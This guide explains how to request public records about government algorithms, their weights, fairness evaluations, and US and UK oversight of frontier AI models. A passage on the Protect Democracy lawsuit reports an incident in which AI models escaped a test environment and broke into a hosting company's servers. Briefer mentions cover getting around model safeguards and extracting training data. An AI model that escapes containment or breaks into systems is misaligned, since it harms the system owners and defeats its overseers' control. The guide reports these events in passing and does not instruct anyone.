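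People sometimes don't need to request the weights of a simple model, because the authority has already published the points. Civio built a simulator of a table of risk variables that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 in deciding on temporary release. It also analysed 250 court decisions to see how the system worked in practice. The simulator lets people calculate a result, and the court decisions help to show what judges do with it, which code and weights can't show.

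### Language models are different

Reading a language model's weights reveals much less. A large model has many billions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as 20 points for a change of address. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside these models, but they can't tell from the weights how a model will assess a particular housing claim.

An outsider with the weights therefore has to run the model, which takes expensive equipment. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, far more than an ordinary laptop has. To test the same system the department uses, the outsider also needs the prompt, the settings and any documents that the department's software adds to each claim.

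Weights can also contain personal data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including people's names and contact details. If the housing department trained a language model on claimants' letters, someone who obtained the weights could try the same thing at leisure. Officials have no reliable way to find and remove names from the weights before release, as they would when redacting a letter.

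A small scoring model carries less of this risk, but still some. If only one person in the training data was over 90 and had eight children, part of the model could reflect that person's case alone. The department can check for such small groups before it releases the model.

Nobody can recall model weights, or any other published document, once people have copied them. Unlike a leaked contract, a model can reveal more over time, because someone who keeps a copy may later use a new method to extract personal data that nobody could extract at the time of release. People can also retrain a capable model to remove its safeguards and use it for something unrelated to the government's purpose.

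There are also good arguments for release. A government that controls all the tests can stop testers from investigating freely and from keeping old versions. Testers who have their own copy can run any test they like, without the department learning what they are looking for or choosing which results to publish. They can also keep a version that the department later replaces, so a claimant who challenges an old decision can find out how that version worked.

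The arguments for release are usually stronger for a scoring model that the government trained itself. Such a model takes little computing power to run, is easy to test and has little use beyond its original purpose. The department should still check it for personal data, and may sometimes have a good argument that fraudsters would exploit the current version. Releasing an older version would then be a reasonable alternative, as in France.

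Privacy risk is usually a better reason to refuse to release a language model trained on people's letters or case files. It is a much weaker reason if the department trained the model only on published guidance. If the department adapted an open-weight model, the original weights are already public, so releasing the changes would do little to help people misuse the model. The decision should then depend mainly on the data the department used to adapt it. When a supplier hosts the model, the question rarely arises because the department probably doesn't hold the weights.

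### Testing a model without releasing it

A department with a good reason to withhold a model can still let outsiders examine it. Access laws generally don't require this, because they give a right to existing records, but a requester can propose it to settle a dispute.

In a **supervised inspection**, a requester reads the code or uses the model on the department's premises, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. This can work well for a rule-based program like BOSCO, because someone who knows the regulations can compare them with the code in a few days. It works less well for a trained model unless the requester can also run it. The agreement should cover only the code or weights, because the inspection is of little use to anyone else if the department can veto the requester's conclusions.

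**Running the requester's tests** is cheaper and keeps the weights secret. The requester might send 100 pairs of invented claims, each pair identical except for nationality, and ask the department to return the scores. A scoring model gives the same answer every time, so 200 runs are enough. A language model's answers can vary, and running each claim 10 times would take 2,000 runs, which is still a small job for a computer.

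The weakness is that the department sees the test claims first and could run them on a different version of the model, by mistake or on purpose. One protection is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. The department would publish the hash of its model before it received the test claims, and an auditor could later check that the file in daily use had the same hash. A department can't do this with a hosted model because it doesn't have the file. It can only record the supplier's version name and the date of the test, and trust that the supplier hasn't changed anything.

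Fraudsters could also use tests like these to learn the criteria if anyone can submit unlimited claims. The department could limit the number of claims or return only the average difference in score between the two groups. But an average can hide a serious problem. If nationality raises the score by 20 points in half the pairs and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the average difference is zero. The department should at least report how many pairs had scores that differed by more than a few points, and in which direction.

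**An independent examiner** can have the code, the weights and the real data together, which outsiders are unlikely to get. Of these methods, only this one can show how the model treated actual claimants. With such access, Rotterdam's audit office warned about the city's model while officials were still using it. The examiner needs technical skill and the freedom to publish, and should not belong to the team that runs the system. In the BOSCO case, two courts accepted a security report by the official who managed the program, which helped the government keep the code secret for years.

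For a government-trained scoring model, a requester should ask for the files first and offer these methods as a fallback. For a language model trained on personal data, it makes more sense to ask for tests or an independent examination from the start. A request for a scoring model might read:

> Please send the original electronic files of the current source code, including the code that prepares the data, and the file containing the trained model. Please also send the list of inputs with their permitted values, the software versions needed to run the model, and any existing test cases with their expected scores. I do not need passwords, database addresses or claimants' data. If you must withhold the current version, please send the most recent retired version. If you withhold that too, please tell me whether you would run 200 invented claims that I supply and give me the scores, or let an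 independent examiner test the model and publish the results.

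## Obtaining evaluations and judging what they show

A requester who wants to find out how often a model is wrong about real people needs records that compare its predictions with what happened later, even if the requester has a copy of the model.

### Which records to ask for

| Record | What it should contain | Words to use in a request |
|---|---|---|
| Validation study | How well the scores matched later events | "any study comparing scores with actual outcomes, including local validations and revalidations" |
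| Fairness analysis | Flags and errors in different groups | "any analysis of referral or error rates by age, sex, disability, ethnicity or nationality, with the figures behind it" |
| Impact assessment | Risks the body foresaw and its plans for them | "every version of the data protection, equality and algorithmic impact assessments" |
| Pilot report | Results of a trial and the decision that followed | "the report or final presentation of any pilot, trial or proof of concept, and its criteria for success" |
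| Monitoring data | Performance since launch | "monthly counts of cases scored, flagged, reviewed and confirmed, and any performance dashboard" |
| Audit report | Findings by people outside the team | "any review by internal audit, an outside auditor or a consultant, and the management response" |

An impact assessment usually contains little about performance. Morgan Currie explained at a mySociety event that British bodies carry out data protection assessments before they design or use a system, and fairness analyses once they have built it. An assessment may therefore describe planned bias checks that the body never carried out.

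Evaluations go by different titles, so a request is safer if it describes their contents as well. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used "fairness analysis", "fairness assessment" and "effectiveness assessment" for work on a single model. A request for "the validation study" might not cover any of it. Mentioning slides and spreadsheets also helps, because staff may never have written up the results as a report.

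A British department may refuse to release the results of a pilot because it is still making policy. Once it has decided on the policy, it can no longer use the policy-making exemption to withhold the statistics that informed the decision.

### A bail score in training and in use

Brauneis and Goodman made 42 requests, and a Florida court released slides about the Arnold Foundation's bail tool in response. The tool scores defendants' risk of failing to appear in court from 1 to 6. The slides give the percentage who failed to appear at each score, both in the data the developers used to build the tool and in actual use.

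| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| In use | 12% | 16% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 30% |

The tool still ranked people correctly in use, since the rate of missed court dates rose with every score, but the differences between scores were smaller. In training, people with the highest score, six, missed court four times as often as people with the lowest (40 per cent against 10). In use, they missed court two and a half times as often (30 per cent against 12). A six in use meant slightly less risk than a four in training, which was 31 per cent. A judge who relied on the training figures would have overestimated the risk of a six by 10 percentage points.

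It would be easy to conclude that the tool had become less accurate, but these figures can't establish that. People in jail have no chance to miss a hearing, so the rates describe only the defendants who were free. Suppose 100 people score six, and judges detain the 50 who seem most likely to disappear. If half of those 50 would have missed court, and 30 per cent of the 50 released people do, the rate for the whole group would have been

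(50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.3) / 100 = 40 per cent

which is exactly the training figure. If judges released all 100 and 30 missed court, the tool really did overestimate the risk. The slides would show 30 per cent in both cases. The training data have the same gap, so a fair comparison needs the number of people detained at each score in both periods.

Courts may also have sent more reminders to people with high scores, or supervised them more closely, which would lower the rate without any fault in the tool. Chance also has a larger effect when the group is small. If only 50 released defendants scored six, chance alone gives a range of about 17 to 43 per cent around the 30. With 1,000 defendants, the range would be about 27 to 33 per cent.

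A requester can ask how many people at each score were assessed, how many were detained or released, and how many missed court, along with the dates and conditions of release. The same Florida circuit should have many newer records. According to Volusia County Pretrial Services' *FY2025 Pretrial Services Annual Report*, the county has used the tool since January 2016 and it is "validated annually". If so, there should be a validation for each year.

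The Center for Effective Public Policy (2025), which promotes the tool, describes it as validated in dozens of jurisdictions and suitable for use anywhere in the United States. That is some evidence that the tool can rank defendants, but a court still has to check what a score of six means locally. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?* found that in Arizona, both the jurisdiction and the score affected whether people missed court. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, from New Mexico, is a better model for a request than the slides because it lists failure rates by court and year and includes separate analyses by race and gender.

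### The benefit-advance model

DWP's Advances Model scores requests for Universal Credit loans and sends the high-risk ones to staff, who approve or refuse them. According to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, DWP had refused to give details despite many freedom of information requests before the National Audit Office confirmed in July 2022 that the department was using machine learning.

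The department later mentioned a fairness analysis of the model in its annual report. Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had published its reassuring conclusion without the results. But requesters could now ask for the analysis by name, and the charity obtained the 11-page document through a freedom of information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. "Statistically significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that a disparity is large, so readers also need the rates to judge its size.

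The department continued to resist wider publication. In December 2024, a minister refused in an answer on Parallel Parliament to publish the results of the model's equality impact assessment, saying this would make the model less effective against fraud. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and DWP promised in response to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

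It did so in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares each group with the largest one, so a figure of 2 means twice as likely.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
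| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

A "correct" referral is one where staff refused the loan. The model referred people over 65 about 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the over-65s made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, so that figure is unreliable.

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the hardest to defend. The model referred them much more often, and was much less likely to be right when it did. If half the referrals in the comparison group were correct, only 29 per cent were correct for the older group, and the model wrongly referred older people about four times as often:

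2.80 × (1 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 4.0

If fewer of the comparison group's referrals were correct, the ratio would be lower, but never below 2.8. Nobody outside DWP can calculate it exactly because the department published ratios without the underlying percentages.

The results for nationality are harder to judge. A referral was about as likely to be correct for a non-UK national as for a UK national, so DWP could argue that the model referred non-UK nationals more often because it found more fraud among their requests. But it also wrongly referred non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate of UK nationals. The model therefore looks reasonably fair if fairness means equally reliable referrals, but not if it means that honest people in every group should face the same risk of a check.

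DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It pointed out that staff don't see the score, and that the median delay for high-risk requests they approved was one day. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

The assessment also left out most protected characteristics. It gave no results for sex or ethnicity because DWP requires a 70 per cent response rate to its optional equality questions, and too few of the people the model flagged had answered them. It stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act defines race to include nationality.

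DWP calculated that the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random check, but its account of the method is unclear. It compared high-risk requests with a sample that combined random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, a figure of 2.9 is almost impossible. Suppose staff found fraud in 30 per cent of high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones. The combined sample would have a fraud rate of 15 per cent, making the model twice as effective, and any fraud among the low-risk requests would lower that ratio. DWP may instead have taken the same percentage of each group, or adjusted the sample to match all requests. Either method would be reasonable, and the counts would show which one DWP used.

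The financial benefit seems small. DWP's most senior official, Peter Schofield, wrote in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department would not say whether this exceeded the model's cost. The department has since sent MPs a letter, dated 10 July 2026, about an effectiveness assessment (Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). A requester can now ask for the assessment itself and the costs.

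In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), relies partly on classified information that nationality is not one of the model's risk factors, but other inputs could still stand in for nationality. The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage, but outsiders can't check this against the referral rates without newer figures.

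An MP's question in October shows how much wording matters. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. DWP's Advances Model sends loan requests to staff for review, so the answer may be literally true. A better question would ask about "any claim or payment request that a model scored as high risk and sent to staff for any kind of check".

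That wording would also cover DWP's newest model. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department was testing AI in November to choose which existing claims to review. Requesters may not have to wait until a trial ends, because Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes fairness analyses of several DWP pilot tools.

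### Missing, borrowed and outdated tests

Often there is no evaluation to release, because a public body can buy a system without testing it. At the mySociety event, Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch said that Essex Police had used facial recognition from the company Corsight for almost a year without completing their own test. The force cited marketing material and a test of another company's algorithm in its equality impact assessment. A requester should ask for every test cited in an assessment and check that each one names the product and version the body uses.

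Even a sound test by the supplier may not apply to the people the government uses the system on. The housing department's score flags 1,000 of 2,000 fraudulent claims and about 4 per cent of honest ones, so one flag in five is right. Suppose another council buys it, and only 500 of its 100,000 claims are fraudulent. If the score works just as well on each kind of claim, it will still detect half the frauds, and the supplier could truthfully advertise the same detection rate to both customers. But it will flag 250 frauds and about 4,060 honest claims, so only about one flag in 17 will be right.

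Test results also become outdated when DWP retrains a model. Its published ratios describe the version it promised to improve. A follow-up request should ask for the date of each retraining since March 2025, any fairness analysis since then, and the change in each ratio. If DWP has retrained the model without repeating the analysis, the old figures are evidence that there was a problem, but not of how large it is now.

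### Tests of language models

Publishing a test can make it useless for evaluating language models. Developers train these models on text from the internet, so a later model's training data may include the questions and answers, and the model may do well by reproducing them. This is a good reason to withhold some questions, but not to withhold the score.

Suppose the housing department uses 500 invented letters to test whether a hosted model summarises claimants' circumstances correctly. It could publish 50 of them with the expected answers, so that outsiders could judge whether the test was realistic, and keep the other 450 private for future tests. If a later model did much better on the 50 than on the rest, the department would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the published answers. A requester can also ask for test letters the department no longer uses.

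The requester also needs the prompt, settings, exact model version and number of attempts. A department that ran each letter through the model five times and counted only the best summary would report a better result than claimants get from a single attempt. The department should also disclose who marked the summaries and how, particularly if another language model did the marking.

Some evaluations describe dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computer networks. It may be risky to publish the exact prompts that produced a working attack or a detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards. The date, the model version, the kind of ability tested and whether the developer fixed the problem are usually safer to release. The risk is greatest in government tests of frontier models and rarely arises in tests of routine tasks, such as summarising a letter about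 rent.

### A minimal useful release

The housing department could fit a useful account of its fraud score on one page. It would first identify the test population, for example all 100,000 claims from April 2025 to March 2026, and say whether any of them were also in the training data. Testing a model on cases it has already learned from usually makes it look better than it is. The page would also give the date of the test, the model version and the threshold of 70. It would then give results for each group as counts:

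| Age | Claims scored | Flagged | Fraud confirmed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 450 | 1,050 |
| 35–54 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 400 | 1,100 |
| 55 and over | 20,000 | 2,000 | 150 | 1,850 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

In these invented figures, 20 per cent of flags are right overall, but only 7.5 per cent are right for people aged 55 and over. The score wrongly flags about 9 per cent of everyone in that group, compared with less than 3 per cent of younger claimants. Readers can use counts to calculate whichever measure of fairness they prefer, which DWP's ratios didn't allow.

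The table does not show how much fraud the score misses. To estimate that, investigators have to check some of the claims the score didn't flag. If they check 2,000 of these at random and find fraud in 21, the department can estimate that about 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged claims are fraudulent. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 600 to 1,400, so the page should include the sample size.

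Finally, the department should list known failures, such as a missing income field that the program reads as zero, and say when it fixed each one. A requester can ask for the test report's section on limitations and the log of reported faults. If the department has never compiled the table, it may still be able to produce its counts with a database query, so the requester should ask for the counts before accepting that no evaluation exists.

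## Requesting the records of government oversight of frontier models

The housing department can produce error rates because it runs the fraud score itself. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually belongs to a private company, and a government that examines it may never use it for anything else. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US government test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The centre that does the testing, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce.

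A requester therefore needs different records, such as the rules for choosing which models to examine, the agreements with companies, the test results, and any messages asking a company to delay a release or limit access. Officials wrote or received these, so the agency should hold them. A request for the model's weights is much less likely to succeed. An American agency that borrows a model for a few weeks probably doesn't control it, for much the same reason that the Department of Energy didn't control CLERVER, and publishing the weights could help criminals.

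A lawsuit in Washington is now testing how far the US federal act reaches into this kind of oversight.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI security, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for early access to models. The benchmarking process is for deciding when a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or find security flaws makes it a "covered frontier model". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision. Under the framework, developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before its release. Selected "trusted partners" would then get the model before everyone else.

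The order also created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, through which the government and AI companies coordinate to find and fix software flaws.

Developers can formally decline to take part, and the order states that the framework is not a licensing requirement (Fortune, 2026). But ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for trusted partners whom nobody has named, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI meanwhile agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief by the non-profit group that later sued to obtain the framework, describes these events.

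After June, companies had reason to wonder what would happen if they declined, so the government's legal authority matters. The order leaves that authority unclear. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the order invokes no existing statute and argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without one.

The White House finished the framework on time and kept it private. An unnamed official told reporters that some things may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies. Companies not invited did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

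Much of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final models.

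Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had still not published it on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

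### From request to lawsuit in 25 days

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four agencies: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and the Treasury. The group asked for the complete text of the framework, records identifying the legal authority and the companies that took part or were considered, and the equivalent records about GOLD EAGLE.

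The group also requested the search terms officials used and the places they searched. Other requesters can request the same details, because it's hard to prove a search was inadequate without knowing how the agency searched.

Only ONCD answered within the ten days an agency has to decide whether to expedite a request. It said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. America First Legal's *Complaint* (2026) describes an earlier, similar dispute, in which the conservative legal group sued in February after ONCD refused to expedite its request and then stopped responding. OSTP replied that the new request had to be submitted a different way. The requester sent it again on 25 August, which restarted the response period after 18 days had passed. Confirming an agency's delivery rules before sending an urgent request can prevent this kind of delay.

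The group sued on 1 September. Three of the agencies still had three days until their ordinary deadline, but the act lets a court separately review an agency's refusal to expedite a request, or its failure to decide in time whether to expedite. A requester with a good case for urgency can therefore reach a judge within weeks.

It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order made before the case is decided. Judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning, any harm from waiting that a later victory couldn't repair, the effect on others, and the public interest. They rarely grant one in a records case, but they have done so when the information would be useless after a known date. In 2005, for example, a judge ordered the Justice Department to release civil rights data before parts of the Voting Rights Act expired.

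The group's most concrete deadline was 30 September, when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire. The act protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and an official had said GOLD EAGLE would be in trouble without it. Congress was already considering an extension to December, but Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says lawmakers would need the same information before the new date.

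The complaint's second argument is that developers release frontier models every few weeks or months, so each delay lets another model pass through a review that nobody can examine. To show how quickly others disclose information, it describes a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research their own analysis. Outsiders could not tell whether the government's review would test for the same failure.

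Protect Democracy (2026) proposed an order requiring the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to produce the records, with an index of anything withheld, by the end of the month. The two sides reached an agreement in September instead. The group narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of legal authority, and records given to AI companies that disclosed the terms of GOLD EAGLE. It dropped its broader request for the names of the participating AI companies.

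The government replied on 30 October, 12 weeks after the original request, and released nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the government refused despite the September agreement.

### Thirty records and four exemptions

The reply included a Vaughn index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small news blog, summarises the index as follows.

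| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government maintained that it could not separate and release any passage from the 60 pages. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

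Exemption 1, the national security exemption, covers information that the government has properly classified. The plaintiff argues mainly from the order's wording, which calls for "a classified benchmarking process" but doesn't describe the framework as classified. The unnamed official also appeared to call the framework unclassified. If so, it is hard to see how the exemption could cover all seven pages.

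The argument has gaps. The order doesn't require secrecy but still allows it, and officials may have copied classified thresholds from the benchmarking process into the framework. An anonymous official's remark probably doesn't count as the official disclosure that American courts require before they treat secret information as public. Judges also tend to accept an agency's plausible prediction of harm to national security. The group stated in its complaint that it does not seek classified information, so it can't easily ask for the framework if a judge finds that officials classified it properly.

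The group can still make the government prove when and how it classified the document. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify a document after someone requests it only if a senior official is personally involved and considers that document individually. If nobody classified the framework before 7 August, the government would have to show that it met these conditions. The group can also ask which classification level applies, because the government's letter predicted "grave damage to national security", which matches neither the usual standard for secret information ("serious" damage) nor the one for top secret information ("exceptionally grave" damage).

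The way officials shared the records is also evidence of whether they considered them classified. Classified information should go only to people with security clearances, over secure systems. If officials sent the 28 messages by ordinary email, or gave the framework to company staff who lacked clearances, they probably did not consider the contents classified at the time.

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold records that another statute requires it to keep secret. To check an agency's claim that a statute qualifies, a good place to look is the Department of Justice's published list of statutes that courts have accepted, which gives the type of information each one protects. The 2015 cybersecurity act protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that someone provides to the federal government. A typical example would be a description of a newly discovered flaw in a bank's software.

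This looks like the government's weakest claim. Officials wrote the framework and sent the trusted partner messages to companies. The messages may repeat names that companies supplied, but a customer's name doesn't describe a cyber threat. The government might argue that giving certain organisations early access is a defensive measure, but that would stretch the definition a long way. The act's expiry date matters less here, because its protections continue for information that companies shared while it was in force.

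**Confidential business information.** The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. Exemption 4 typically protects customer lists, so this exemption claim is stronger. In *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block also expects the order's confidentiality terms to matter to developers worried about public disclosure requests.

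But a list of approved customers also records government decisions. If ONCD cleared one bank and rejected its competitor, the public and the competitor both have an interest in knowing that. The government has a reasonable security argument for withholding the names, since a spy who knew which companies had early access to a powerful model could try to break into them. That argument doesn't apply to the number of partners, the kinds of organisation or any standard conditions in the messages, so the government could remove the names and release the rest.

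**Presidential and deliberative privilege.** Exemption 5 protects certain internal government communications, including legal advice, discussions before a decision, and communications with the president and close advisers. The draft order fits this exemption well. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the president refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The withheld draft is dated three days later and includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. It appears to record lawyers and officials reworking the order before the president approved it.

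The same exemption fits the framework poorly. Discussions before a decision are privileged so that officials can speak frankly, but this framework was finished and officials had already started explaining it to companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that agencies can't use this privilege to withhold the rules they actually apply, which lawyers call working law.

The government has a better chance with the presidential privilege, which can also cover final documents. But in 2013 a judge in the same Washington court rejected a similar claim by the Obama administration, which had withheld a presidential directive on foreign aid. The judge ordered its release because officials had distributed it widely as policy for agencies to follow. If the White House gave its framework to private companies, the facts here favour disclosure at least as much. The 2013 ruling doesn't bind other judges, though,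 and the directive was unclassified.

### How to use a Vaughn index

A plaintiff who receives an index can challenge the search, each exemption and the claim that no releasable text can be separated from the exempt text. The government then has to support the index with sworn statements. The judge can also read the records in private, which would take an afternoon for only 60 pages.

An index only has to give enough detail for the judge to decide whether an exemption applies. *Government Accountability & Oversight v. SEC* (2025), the Justice Department's summary of a case about emails, describes a ruling that an index need not list the role of every person mentioned. A plaintiff will therefore do better to name a missing fact that affects the exemption, such as the date of classification, than to complain that the entries are short.

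Refusals to release any part of a document deserve particular suspicion. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that 19 documents the CIA had withheld in full were already public. The plaintiff had filed copies in the case, and the CIA had not addressed this. The judge ordered the agency to produce the documents with a new index justifying any remaining redactions. Someone who wants the AI framework could look for passages made public in company statements or testimony to Congress, and ask the government why it still withholds them.

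### What the index revealed

The index reveals the framework's title, date and length, and shows that the government set out the review of the most powerful AI models in the country in seven pages. There may be separate technical documents, but now that the group knows the framework's title, it can ask for any annex or guidance to it.

In the 28 messages, the government says it drew the partners from customer lists that companies had submitted, and it then sent the cleared names back to the labs. This suggests that a developer proposes who should get early access and the government approves some or all of the names. Companies that aren't already customers of a lab might have no way to become trusted partners, which would be a serious disadvantage for a small security firm. This reading is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without the framework.

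The first email went out on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the written rules. The last is dated 17 September, more than two weeks after the lawsuit began. On average, officials sent one every three days. We can't infer from this rate how many models or partners they cleared, because one decision could have led to several emails.

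For legal authority, the government cited only the draft executive order. It may have found no final document explaining which statute allows the framework or GOLD EAGLE, or the explanation may be in the files of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which wasn't among the four agencies the group sued. A separate request to that office for any final opinion on Executive Order 14409 would help show which is true, although courts often let the office withhold its advice.

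The index also lists no record described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the terms may appear only in an internal document, which the narrowed request did not cover because it was limited to records that the government had given to AI companies. A new request for "records sufficient to show the conditions on which companies participate" would cover both kinds of record.

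So far, the leaks have revealed more about the framework's contents than the lawsuit has. But Axios relied on anonymous sources, while the index is the government's own account, which it can't easily deny later. Each source also makes the other more useful. For example, a requester who knows from the leaks that the framework requires access logs can ask for the section about logs and argue that it contains no benchmarks.

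### Which American bodies must answer

The group sued ONCD and OSTP, two offices within the Executive Office of the President, and had to show that the federal act covered them. Such an office counts as an agency only if it has substantial authority of its own and doesn't merely advise the president. In its complaint, the group points out that OSTP has its own freedom of information regulations and that ONCD proposed some in March 2026. By contrast, an appeals court ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council is not an agency. If the White House moved the review of AI models to the council's staff, a request to them would fail before anyone considered an exemption.

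There is a similar question about whether the Freedom of Information Act covers advisory bodies outside the president's office. In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend policy on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. EPIC, the campaign group that surveyed states' AI contracts, requested the commission's records and sued. The government argued that the commission wasn't an agency because it only gave advice.

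A federal judge in Washington ruled for EPIC in December 2019. The act's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission as an independent establishment in that branch. The judge saw no reason to require that such a body also have power to make decisions. In 2020 the same judge ruled that the commission also had to follow the open-meetings law for advisory committees. EPIC later obtained internal records, including a presentation comparing American and Chinese technology.

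The ruling is a useful precedent for anyone requesting records from a commission on frontier AI, especially one that Congress creates by statute and places in the executive branch. It doesn't help with requests for records from a group of advisers inside the White House, and because it is a trial court decision, it doesn't bind other judges.

CAISI is an easier case because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that the federal act clearly covers. The lawsuit named a different Commerce bureau, but NIST also helped develop the framework, according to Wilson Sonsini, so a requester could ask NIST for its own copy of the framework and any comments it made. Records would be much harder to get from the NSA because a 1959 statute lets it withhold information about almost any of its activities.

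The main difficulty in getting records from CAISI is probably the type of agreement it signs. Federal laboratories often work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements. If a developer's agreement with CAISI is one of these, federal law forbids the release of the company's confidential information. The law also lets the agency withhold its own results for up to five years, a long time for a frontier model, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. The agreement is the first record to request because it shows which rule applies to the results.

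CAISI has also published evaluations voluntarily. In 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute, it released joint reports with its British counterpart on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These reports show which kinds of results the centre considers safe to release. If it refuses to give even the date and general subject of a newer test, a requester can ask what has changed.

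### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and requests for its records go to the department. The same department released Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts.

The grounds for refusal resemble the American ones, but British and EU law more often require officials to weigh the public interest.

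| Ground for refusal | US federal act | UK act | EU Regulation 1049/2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | No public interest test | Public interest test, except for information from or about the security services | No public interest test |
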